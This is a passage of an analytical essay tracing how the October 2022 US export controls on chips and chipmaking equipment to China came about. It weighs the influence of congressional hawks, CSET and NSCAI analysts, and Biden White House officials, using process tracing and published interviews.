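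The Department of Commerce extended its export restrictions to SMIC on 18 December 2020. It cited evidence of SMIC's dealings with military companies and China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology at the service of the armed forces. But the restriction was fairly mild. Commerce would presume that it would deny licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. Commerce would decide on everything else case by case, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Five days later the Bureau of Industry and Security published a separate list of Chinese and Russian military end users, under a rule it had widened earlier in the year, according to Dorsey (2021).

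### What members of Congress asked for

Some Republicans in Congress thought this was much too weak. In September 2020 the China Task Force (2020), fifteen House Republicans led by Michael McCaul of Texas, made more than 400 recommendations on China policy. Democratic leaders had refused to take part. The members wanted the government to presume that any product with both civilian and military uses would reach the Chinese military if shipped to China, whatever the buyer had promised. They also wanted quick agreements with allies on chipmaking equipment, because the existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more than 40 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus.

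They were also impatient with Commerce, which had not yet drawn up the list of "emerging and foundational" technologies that the 2018 Act required. They wrote that if its Bureau of Industry and Security could not make progress, Congress should consider giving the job to someone else.

Two weeks later McCaul said the House Foreign Affairs Committee was reviewing new chip controls, possibly including some on design software. Commerce would not say whether it was working with the committee, but it had already started its own broad review, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2020).

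McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio attacked the SMIC listing within three days of its announcement, calling it "done for show" in a letter published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020). They objected to the word "uniquely", citing a comment from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, that nearly 95% of the tools needed for the most advanced chips could be carried over from older production lines, so hardly any tool was unique to chips below 10 nanometres. They asked Commerce to cover all equipment "capable of producing" chips at 16 nanometres, and to apply the foreign direct product rule to SMIC as it had to Huawei.

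McCaul went further in April 2021, this time with Senator Tom Cotton. Reuters called the two "China hawks" (Freifeld, 2021). They were responding to a Washington Post story about Phytium, a supposedly civilian Chinese company that had used American software to design chips for supercomputers at a military laboratory for hypersonic weapons. That laboratory had been on the Entity List for more than twenty years, and McCaul and Cotton concluded that the "end-user based approach" had failed. In their letter, they asked for a licence requirement on all chip-design software sold to China and a foreign direct product rule on chips of 14 nanometres or below designed by any Chinese company (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*).

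This letter is the best single piece of evidence that hawks would have tightened chip restrictions further without AI safety advocates. Eighteen months before the October 2022 rule, two prominent Republicans asked for controls that covered a whole country and were defined by a technical threshold. They gave military reasons and did not mention AI.

It was easy for McCaul and Cotton to write a letter, however. They did not have to answer to the equipment makers that stood to lose sales, or to persuade the Dutch and the Japanese, and by 2021 their party controlled neither the White House nor either chamber of Congress. Opinion in Washington was also divided. Layton (2020), in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, sorted the debate over chipmaking equipment into three camps, which favoured no restrictions, a balanced approach and full technological decoupling. A blog post from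 after NSCAI's final report, *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, described a consensus forming around the middle position, which was to control only selected equipment and selected companies, and only in step with allies. If that reading was correct, Washington was drifting towards a much narrower policy than the one McCaul wanted.

The Republicans' requests also went unanswered for a long time. In March 2022 Rubio and McCaul (2022) were still asking for the 16-nanometre threshold, fifteen months after they first proposed it. If The Wire China's account is right, President Biden had privately approved wider controls by early 2022, so the two may have been pressing an administration that was already about to tighten the rules. Their failure to get a quick change to the SMIC rule therefore doesn't show that congressional pressure had no effect,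 because Commerce might have acted on their requests if nobody in the White House had been preparing wider controls.

### What was missing

Before 2021, besides restricting named companies, the United States had long required licences for some kinds of chipmaking equipment sold anywhere in China, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. These controls had little effect, because they left out whole categories of tools, such as those for etching, and because officials seldom refused licences. Exporters filed only seven licence applications for such equipment in 2018, and the government approved them all, according to CSET figures cited in the blog post on equipment controls.

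The United States had no performance-based restriction on finished AI chips that applied to every buyer in China. A Chinese internet company that was not on any restriction list could buy Nvidia's best processors. The measures Republicans requested in their letters of 2020 and 2021 would have left this largely unchanged, because they dealt with China's ability to design and manufacture chips. None of the requests was for Commerce to stop American companies from selling AI processors to Chinese customers. A threshold in nanometres would not have singled out AI chips either, because it is based on how finely a factory can make a chip and so covers phone processors as well as those built for training AI systems.

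The older policy also rested on a different idea of how far behind China should be. William Reinsch, who helped to create it, describes it in CSIS's *Export Controls* as thirty years of selling China older technology and spending the proceeds on the next generation. The permitted level rose as American technology improved. The October 2022 rule fixed the level instead, so that the restrictions would cover a growing share of chips each year. Reinsch thought the old policy was "running out of gas" in any case. The hawks' proposed fixed thresholds of 14 or 16 nanometres would also have broken with it, a further sign that they were ready to abandon it. But their proposals applied to chip manufacturing rather than to the computing power that Chinese AI developers could buy.

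### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Judging by the record up to early 2021, some further tightening was very likely. The government had taken a new step every year since 2018, the steps were getting larger, and the loudest complaint from Congress was that they were too small. A Republican administration was already restricting what factories in Taiwan could make for Huawei, which is evidence against the view that safety advocates invented chip controls on China.

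The same record is little help in estimating when a broader rule would have come. In the earlier example, a rule had a 70% chance of arriving 18 months late without the advocates. Evidence from 2018 to 2020 might justify raising the 70%, but it doesn't show whether the delay would have been six, 18 or 36 months, or whether there would have been one at all. A second Trump administration might have given McCaul what he asked for in 2021, or might have traded the controls away in a negotiation with Beijing.

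A simple comparison of policy before and after January 2021 would credit the officials from CSET with the effects of other changes too. They arrived with a new president, a new Commerce secretary and a new national security adviser. Over the following two years, AI chips became far more powerful, and China went on building its own chip industry.

The comparison is weakest on why the controls focused on AI. The hawks cared about AI, but as one technology among several. The China Task Force named it alongside semiconductors, quantum computing, 5G and robotics as industries that China hoped to dominate. AI doesn't appear in the Republican letters of December 2020 and April 2021. McCaul and Rubio did mention it in March 2021, when they wrote to ask the new administration to stop ASML from selling SMIC an older type of lithography machine. Their letter, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's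 *McCaul, Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC*, lists AI as one use of the chips these machines make and cites NSCAI's new report to support the request.

So the hawks were already reading the work of the commission on which Matheny sat, and the baseline includes some of the influence it is supposed to exclude. How much this matters depends on the date. The Jinhua listing and the start of the campaign over ASML came before CSET existed. Huawei's listing came four months after CSET's launch and rested on a criminal case. By 2020, however, CSET and NSCAI were both publishing on chips, and Allen considers them the two most influential bodies outside government on the subject. If their work had already influenced Congress or Commerce by then, attributing everything before 2021 to the hawks would understate the advocates' influence.

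The analysts' later proposals also relied on a power that hawks had first used against Huawei for their own reasons. Chris McGuire, who led research at NSCAI before joining the Biden administration, told The Wire China that his colleagues had noticed a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to use it.

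## Policy papers compared with the October 2022 export rule

Analysts at CSET and NSCAI published their advice on chip controls between January 2019 and March 2021, often naming specific countries and types of machine. The Commerce Department's rule of 7 October 2022 is fairly close to that advice on chipmaking equipment. It differs on AI chips, because CSET's analysts had wanted American companies to keep selling them to China.

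### Two tests from process tracing

Political scientists often use process tracing to explain a single decision. They work out what evidence would exist if each rival explanation were true, then look for it in documents, dates and testimony. Stephen Van Evera named two of the tests they use.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a theory is true. For example, the theory that CSET's papers shaped the rule would be hard to defend if nobody at CSET had written about chip controls before October 2022. Passing the test proves little, because false theories can pass it too. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the theory were true, such as an unusual threshold that appears in one think-tank paper and then in the rule. Finding such evidence nearly proves the theory, but not finding it weakens the theory only slightly, because most influence doesn't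 leave evidence of this kind.

Bayes' rule expresses the difference in numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability if it is false)

As an invented example, suppose someone thinks a theory is 50% likely. Hoop evidence might have a 95% chance of turning up if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Finding it would raise the theory's probability only to 61%, while failing to find it would lower the probability to 11%. For smoking-gun evidence, the chances might be 30% and 2%. Finding it would raise the probability to 94%, while failing to find it would lower the probability only to 42%.

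### What CSET's analysts recommended

In the month CSET opened, Jason Matheny set out its position in a reply to the Commerce Department, which had asked for public comments on which emerging technologies to control. Matheny (2019) argued that controls on AI software would fail because software is hard to define and easy to copy, and that AI chips were "not currently desirable points of export control". He considered chipmaking equipment a better target because the machines are large, fragile and very hard to copy, and companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made more than 90% of them.

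Matheny's main objection to controlling chips was import substitution, in which a country that can't buy a foreign product learns to make its own. His example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. By his account, US controls stopped Intel from supplying the processors, so China designed replacements, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and China's chip industry gained the money and the experience.

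Ben Buchanan was less definite when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee that July. In *Export Control Reform Implementation* (Buchanan 2019), he said that if export controls suited AI at all, they should apply to hardware, "likely" including the machines that make AI chips. He didn't rule out controls on the chips themselves, but he insisted that any hardware controls would work only if allies joined in. In August 2020 he expanded the testimony's account of the AI triad into a CSET paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*.

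Carrick Flynn had worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining CSET. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, repeated most of Matheny's letter, sometimes word for word, but argued that chips were "not yet" a promising target for controls. If the government controlled chips before the equipment used to make them, he argued, China would build its own factories with imported machines. Flynn suspected that this had already happened with the TaihuLight supercomputer, whose replacement processors China may have made on American equipment. His argument therefore allowed for chip controls once strict equipment controls were in place.

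Tarun Chhabra, later a White House official, co-wrote another CSET report from the same month, *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020). It proposed ten projects for the United States and its allies, the third of which was to "exploit hardware chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few companies or countries that they can cut off everyone who depends on it. The report recommended that the Netherlands and Japan help restrict equipment. It assumed that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would continue selling China their best AI chips, and recommended that they agree on the terms.

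In April 2020, Saif Khan and Flynn set out the fullest version of the plan in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They gave priority to lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nanometres or below, a level the industry had reached in 2007. The supplier countries usually granted the licences they required for these machines, but Khan and Flynn wanted them refused. Under their plan, China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6% as its existing machines wore out, or from 3% to 0.2% if more advanced chips were given more weight.

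Khan and Flynn wanted the democracies to "export chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes" and refuse sales only to its armed forces and surveillance agencies. Ordinary Chinese companies would then have little reason to pay for worse domestic chips, and the democracies could threaten to stop sales if China misused the chips.

Khan still held this view in 2021. In January, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommended limiting what China's chip industry could buy so that China would remain dependent on imported chips. In March, *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (Khan 2021) asked the Senate for tighter equipment controls with allies and strict limits on sales to human rights abusers. Khan also wanted the United States to look for ways to work with China to "avoid races to the bottom". He didn't ask for a general ban on chip sales.

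The equipment makers found it inconsistent to sell China chips but restrict the machines that make them. In 3D InCites' *Revamping U.S. Export Controls to Benefit the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), a representative of their trade association, SEMI, asked why Washington did not also want to keep China dependent on American equipment. The usual reasons for selling chips, such as earning revenue and discouraging China from making its own, also applied to machines. CSET's answer was that machines were much harder to replace, an engineering claim that could turn out to be wrong.

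### What NSCAI recommended

NSCAI began recommending equipment controls before Flynn's brief appeared. In January 2020 the law firm MassPoint pointed exporters to an earlier report in which the commission favoured controls on American and allied AI hardware, "in particular" chipmaking equipment. Matheny sat on the commission, so its report is not independent support for CSET's position.

The commission's final report of March 2021 also favoured equipment controls. In his Stimson Center article, Baums counts 14 uses of "choke points" in the report. It urged the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced lithography machines, and it singled out chips at 16 nanometres and below as the most useful for AI. It did not propose a general ban on selling AI chips. Its overall goal, quoted in Davis's first article, was to stay "at least two generations ahead" of China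 in the most advanced microelectronics.

Baums traces the chokepoint idea, as far as he knows, to Flynn and Khan's 2020 articles. Matheny's letter is more than a year older than those articles, and US officials were already pressing the Dutch over ASML's machine when he wrote it. Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch refusal to renew ASML's licence as a "commendable start" to their approach. Bown (2020) mentions reports from late March 2020, a month before Khan and Flynn's paper, that the Trump administration was planning restrictions on chipmaking equipment. On this part of the policy, CSET's analysts were at least partly justifying something the government had already begun.

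### What the rule did

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that had a total processing performance (speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI systems, just met both thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse a licence, with no exception for civilian buyers.

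The rule also covered supercomputers and chip factories. Suppliers needed a licence for chips and other items bound for a Chinese supercomputer capable of 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic. The rule restricted some American chipmaking tools outright. It also required a licence for any American item that a supplier knew would go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, meaning processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below and memory chips beyond set limits. The Bureau would by default refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and consider foreign-owned ones case by case.

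The rule also required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before helping those factories develop or make advanced chips, even if no American product was involved. Within days, Americans working in China's chip industry had stopped work for fear of breaking the rule.

The Bureau gave military and human rights reasons for the rule. It said that China used supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other advanced missiles, and that advanced AI helped the Chinese state monitor its citizens. It did not mention accidents with advanced AI or loss of human control over it.

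### The proposals and the rule side by side

| Item | CSET's analysts, 2019–2021 | Other earlier proposals or practice | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Keep selling to civilian buyers; refuse military and surveillance users | NSCAI proposed no general ban; the Republican letters did not ask for one | Licence needed for chips above a threshold, whoever the buyer in China |
| Equipment | Refuse lithography machines for 45 nanometres or below, and other tools that are hard to replace | NSCAI and the Republican letters focused on 16 nanometres | Licence needed for some tools, and for any American item going to factories at 16 or 14 nanometres or below |
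| Allies | Act with the Netherlands and Japan | NSCAI and the China Task Force also wanted agreements with allies | The United States acted alone |
| Chips made abroad | Agree terms of sale with Taiwan and South Korea | McCaul and Cotton wanted a foreign direct product rule on all advanced Chinese-designed chips | Foreign direct product rule on chips above the threshold and on supercomputers |
| US persons | Absent from Flynn's brief and from his paper with Khan | Older rules limited help with weapons of mass destruction | Licence needed to help advanced chip factories |
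| Size of the lead | Keep China dependent on imports | NSCAI wanted at least two generations | Fixed thresholds, so that the gap would grow |
| Reasons | Weapons, surveillance, leverage over China | Weapons | Weapons, surveillance |

Well before the government acted, CSET's analysts had identified hardware as the part of AI that governments could control. This had to be true for CSET's papers to have influenced the rule, but it doesn't prove that they did.

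Nothing in the rule proves that it drew on the policy papers, however. Its threshold of 16 or 14 nanometres is closer to the one in McCaul and Rubio's letter of December 2020 than to Khan and Flynn's 45 nanometres. Even the resemblance to the letter is weak evidence of influence, because chipmakers switched to a new, three-dimensional type of transistor at about this size, and anyone looking for a natural dividing line would probably have found it.

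Davis thought the rule's passage on weapons could have come straight from a CSET paper. Khan and Flynn, like the rule, mention both hypersonic and nuclear weapons. But McCaul and Cotton's 2021 letter was about a hypersonics laboratory, and in 2015, years before CSET existed, the government refused to let Intel supply processors to Chinese supercomputer centres, citing fears of nuclear weapons research.

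The rule's equipment controls were in one respect milder than CSET's plan. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that China's access to older lithography machines has let its chipmakers expand much faster than US policymakers expected, and that SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process. CSET's proposed 45-nanometre limit would probably have covered many of those machines if the Dutch and the Japanese had enforced it from 2020.

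### From selling chips to withholding them

Davis wrote that Congress had been hearing testimony for "something much like" the rule three years before it came out. This is true of the rule's equipment controls but not its chip controls. Matheny and Flynn had warned that restricting chips would help China's chip industry, and Khan and Flynn's plan relied on continued sales. Once the United States stops selling chips to China, it can no longer threaten to cut off sales and can only offer to resume them.

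The rule could differ from the papers for a few reasons even if no one ignored them. Flynn had objected to imposing chip controls before equipment controls, and the rule imposed both at once, which meets much of his objection. It doesn't meet Khan and Flynn's objection, because they wanted chip sales to continue even after the equipment controls took effect.

Officials may also have decided that China would replace American chips whatever the United States did. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* argues that Chinese leaders had made replacing them a national security priority before Biden took office. If so, the United States would lose little by withholding chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* uses a similar argument against selling China more powerful chips now. This argument answers Matheny's worry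 about import substitution only if the restrictions do not speed up China's effort. Baums reports that they did, because Chinese companies that had preferred foreign suppliers now had to buy from domestic ones.

In practice, the rule preserved some of the dependence strategy, because Nvidia could still sell China chips just below the threshold. According to CSIS (2025), the Bureau later judged these chips "nearly comparable" for training AI models. But the way Nvidia got round the threshold, and the Bureau's decision to close the gap a year later, suggest that the gap was an oversight rather than a deliberate compromise.

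NSCAI had asked for a lead of at least two generations, but this goal changed as well. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the old policy of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" and called for "as large of a lead as possible", according to Baums's article for the Stimson Center.

Neither CSET's papers nor the Republican letters had asked for a ban on selling the best AI chips to any buyer in China, so the ban was the least expected part of the rule. Officials may have added it because their view of AI changed after the papers came out. Brookings' *If Superintelligence Isn't Imminent, the Trump Administration May Be Right to Loosen Advanced Chip Export Controls* cites Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who attributes the chip restrictions to concern about "scaling laws", the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers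 use more computing power.

### Compute governance and economic chokepoints

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, traces the controls further back, to two "wellsprings". The first is compute governance, the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting computing hardware. He says it first became popular among people working on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), and cites early papers by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. The second is enthusiasm for chokepoints among Washington officials, members of Congress and think tanks. He believes that CSET helped combine the two by treating China as the main target.

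There is good evidence that people and ideas moved between these groups. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) brought Oxford's work on AI governance to a national-security readership. Six months later, Flynn thanked Jade Leung in his brief. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), an Oxford review of the US government's powers over AI whose acknowledgements include Flynn and Matheny. Buchanan relied on OpenAI's estimate that the computing power behind the leading AI systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Triolo's theory requires links like these, and they clearly existed, but they don't prove the theory.

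Triolo's dates are less convincing. He says that a general concern about misuse became a focus on China in 2021 and 2022, but CSET's analysts had that focus from the start. Matheny warned in January 2019 of "substantial risks" if democracies lost their lead in AI, and a year later Flynn wanted to keep China's AI development reliant on democratic suppliers. If compute governance turned into policy against China, it did so at least two years earlier than Triolo suggests, perhaps with CSET's founding.

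Chokepoints also have a much longer history than AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to the Soviet bloc, and in the 1990s American officials argued over how many operations per second to allow in computers sold to China and Russia. Imbrie and colleagues cited the US use of SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments, to strengthen sanctions on Iran. In April 2018 the Trump administration cut off American chips to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* describes this as the start of the new era of chip controls. Chinese leaders think similarly about dependence. Pottinger (2023) quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called for foreign supply chains to depend more on China, to deter anyone who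 might cut China off.

Of Triolo's two sources, economic statecraft fits the October 2022 rule much better than compute governance does. A rule based on economic statecraft would target a rival state and take advantage of there being few suppliers, and its stated reasons would be military. A rule based purely on compute governance would apply to anyone who trained a large enough AI system, whatever their country, and its stated purpose would be to prevent catastrophe. The US reporting requirement of October 2023 came closer to this.

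The way the rule scores chips is the exception. Scientists usually simulate weapons with 64-bit arithmetic, on which the A100 scores only 1,248, below the threshold of 4,800. It scores 4,992 on the 16-bit arithmetic that developers use to train AI. So although the rule's stated reasons were mostly about weapons, whoever chose the measure was thinking about AI training. This is some evidence for Triolo's account, but a hawk who wanted to slow Chinese AI and had never worried about AI safety would also have had good reason to choose this measure.

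### What similar wording cannot prove

The proposals may match because they dealt with the same market. Three countries made over 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment, so anyone trying to hold back China's chip industry would soon think of equipment controls. Kucer, in *AI Export Controls for National Security*, a post for CSIS, called such equipment "the essential thing to control". In April 2020, the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper, CNAS's *Countering China’s Technonationalism* (2020) also urged democracies to rethink their exports because China depended on foreign chip technology. By August 2021, former national-security officials were asking the Senate for wider equipment controls, and members of both parties seemed to agree, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Export Controls, CFIUS Resources Needed to Counter China, Former Officials Tell Senate* (2021).

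A government can also follow advice when it would have done the same thing anyway. Matheny had advised the Commerce Department to control AI software only in narrow cases, and a year later, according to Bown, the Trump administration restricted AI software for satellite imagery. Software companies also had good reason to want narrow rules, so we can infer almost nothing about Matheny's influence from this match.

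CSET's analysts may still have influenced the rule despite the mismatch over chips, because they may have changed their minds. Khan joined the National Security Council staff in April 2021, a month after his Senate testimony and eighteen months before the rule. Chris McGuire told Congress that he worked on export controls at NSCAI and then at the State Department and the White House (McGuire 2025). Their advice in government may have differed from what they or their colleagues had published. The memos that would show when officials decided to include the chips, and who persuaded them, are not public.

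## What officials say about why the controls were adopted

Three investigations have reconstructed the October 2022 decision from interviews with people who worked on it. WIRED's investigation (August 2025) draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and experts. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. A Carnegie Endowment study of Biden's China strategy (2026) draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. Several of the people most involved have also given interviews under their own names.

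The accounts broadly agree that a small group of White House officials, most of them from CSET, pressed for wide controls, that the economic departments wanted narrower ones, and that Biden sided with the White House group. But this agreement is weaker evidence than the number of interviews suggests, because the accounts share sources. The Carnegie Endowment's account thanks Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan in its acknowledgements, and The Wire China quotes McGuire and Sullivan. Many of the other sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether two similar remarks came from two people or one.

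The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that what officials told it included "perhaps self-aggrandizements". It checked their accounts against reporting from the time, though some of that reporting presumably came from the same officials. Accounts also conflict in places. Carnegie describes the makers of chipmaking equipment as fairly supportive of the controls because they sold less to China, but The Wire China reports that the three largest American makers lobbied hard against the rules and continued to do a great deal of business there.

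### From the transition to Biden's approval

Work on equipment controls began before Biden took office. According to The Wire China, the incoming officials were instructed to start on them during the transition, so someone more senior already wanted the policy. This is the step that other officials in their place would most easily have taken. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan says the first Trump administration "pioneered" this kind of restriction when it stopped ASML's sale. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security under Biden, speaks of "continuity of action" between the two administrations in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. Both men have a reason to stress this, because the controls are easier to defend if both parties built them, but the record from 2018 to 2020 supports their account.

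Sullivan told the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk that he had created a technology and national security directorate at the National Security Council "from whole cloth" (ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*). Chhabra ran it, and Matheny oversaw technology policy across the council and the White House science office. If neither had been available, Sullivan would have hired somebody else, who would probably have proposed technology restrictions on China. It is harder to say whether that person would have thought of restricting AI chips.

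McGuire helped Chhabra look for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and for the legal powers to exploit them. He had come from the State Department by way of NSCAI rather than CSET, so he doesn't count as a safety-linked official. He might well have been there with much the same ideas even if nobody from CSET had joined the government, although he had learned some of them at NSCAI, where Matheny was a commissioner.

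According to WIRED, Chhabra and Matheny took their case to Estevez, whose Bureau would have to write the rule. Estevez had spent most of his career at the Pentagon. He told The Wire China that he had testified many times for "technological overmatch", the principle that American forces should always have better equipment than their enemies, and he compared access to the best chips with having better radar. An official with no link to AI safety could probably have won him over with the same proposal.

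By the summer of 2021 the directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, which the cabinet-level committee on national security approved. A first plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The plan seems to have included the foreign direct product rule by then. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party that year why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States used the rule against Russia two months later, after the invasion of Ukraine.

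### The extension to AI chips

Sometime in 2021 the plan expanded from chipmaking equipment to AI chips. Khan had not asked for a general ban on chip sales in his Senate testimony that March, so he and his colleagues seem to have changed their position within months of entering government.

Buchanan's recollection omits this change. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he says that many of the group had written about the policy in 2019 and 2020 and that "the theory was worked out long before". That is true of the equipment controls but not of the chip ban.

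Buchanan traces his conviction about compute to 2020. That year, Dario Amodei and colleagues, some of whom later founded Anthropic, published a paper on scaling laws, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that seemed to confirm them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the directorate's staff assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. They also consulted leading AI companies informally, which gave the companies a way to influence the decision without going through a think tank.

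The White House group met real opposition inside the government over how far the controls should go, though every department accepted that some were necessary. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department supported the National Security Council, while the Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury wanted more limited controls. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought China would catch up whatever the United States did. They preferred to keep China dependent on American technology, which would give Washington leverage, and feared that a ban would push it to build its own chip industry.

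This is very close to what Khan and Flynn had argued in 2020. On AI chips, the Treasury was defending CSET's published position against people who had worked at CSET. If different officials had held the White House posts and taken CSET's papers at face value, the Treasury's view might have won.

It is therefore hardest to say who else would have taken the step of extending the controls to chips. The most likely candidate is the Pentagon, which worried that the Chinese armed forces were catching up and wanted to deny them the most advanced processors. The Carnegie study describes no separate Pentagon plan, but the Pentagon had little reason to draft one once the National Security Council had taken on the job.

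Biden chose the stronger version. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he thought it common sense that the United States should not give China technology that could endanger American lives. The sources differ on when the argument ended. The Wire China reports that he had signed off by early 2022, while the Carnegie account describes a dispute between departments that kept delaying the final decision. He may have approved the controls in principle and left the departments to argue over the details.

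### August to October 2022

Officials hurried to adopt the controls in the summer of 2022 for two reasons. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. There was also a crisis over Taiwan. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island on 2 August, and in the week after she left, China sent almost 200 aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone and fired missiles into the surrounding waters.

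A former official told The Wire China that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls. An official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment recalls that the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The remarks are so similar that they may have come from the same person. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The news came out on 1 September, and weeks of confusion and criticism followed before the full rule appeared, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*.

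The crisis probably had more influence on the month the controls were adopted than on the policy itself. A plan had existed since late 2021, and the former official quoted by The Wire China said the controls were not a direct response to China's exercises. Without Pelosi's visit, the H100 would still have given the White House a reason to act that year, though opponents inside the government might have delayed the controls a few more months.

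The administration also decided not to wait for Japan and the Netherlands, which had been reluctant to join. This went against the published advice of CSET's analysts, who had insisted for years that controls needed allied support. Estevez called the decision a "down payment" that would show the allies that the United States was willing to bear some of the cost itself. By the end of January 2023, both governments had agreed to follow. Any administration with a finished rule and slow negotiations might have made the same choice, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the idea came from the former CSET staff.

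### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, between the letter to Nvidia and the full rule, Sullivan gave a speech that changed the stated aim of US export controls. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the government had until then blocked sales of technology that was likely to be used for military purposes, or sales that would weaken the American advantage in commercial technologies with possible military uses. Sullivan said the US should maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in "foundational" technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, rather than a lead of a couple of generations.

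In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Kevin Wolf, the former head of the export-control system, called Sullivan's speech a "transformational document". But Biden had already approved the controls, and Sullivan was announcing that decision.

Explaining the new aim, Sullivan later told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT, he and his colleagues believed that AI would "transform basically everything" and that an advantage in AI depended on compute. The Carnegie study gives an engineering reason, which is that enough older chips working together could soon match the newest ones, so a lead of two generations would protect very little.

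Chhabra gives a historical explanation in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He points out that the allies' Cold War controls never aimed to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. The two-generation rule became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major enemy. A hawk with no interest in AI could accept this argument in full, whereas Sullivan's argument depends on a belief about AI that few people in Washington held in 2022.

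The rule was also less sweeping than the speech. Sullivan called for a large lead, but he also called for a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a short list of technologies. One former senior official complained to the Carnegie Endowment that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people". That vagueness may have helped the departments agree on it. Buchanan, who says his own view was "always maximalist", told ChinaTalk that Sullivan had to balance other concerns. In hindsight, Buchanan would have acted sooner on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and would have started in 2022 with the performance measure that the Bureau adopted in 2023.

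### The reasons officials give

| Reason | Who gives it | What in the October 2022 rule fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a race to AGI | Biden officials, as reported by the Carnegie Endowment | Nothing explicit |
| Language models and other advanced AI | Chhabra, Buchanan, Sullivan | The threshold fits the arithmetic used to train AI |
| Nuclear and hypersonic weapons, supercomputers | The Bureau's published justification | Separate limits on supercomputers |
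| General military advantage | Estevez; Biden, by Carnegie's account | No exception for civilian buyers |

The published reasons for the rule were mostly about weapons, and two people who worked on it have given ChinaTalk different accounts of that emphasis. Buchanan said that everything in the public justification was "completely true" and that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Chhabra said that "a big focus" in 2022 was the development of language models, but that the use of chips for nuclear modelling and weapons design was the easiest thing for people to understand. He added that China did use chips this way, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

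Chhabra's account is the more informative of the two because it weakens the official case for a policy he still defends. It also fits the rule's performance threshold, which was better suited to AI training than to weapons simulation.

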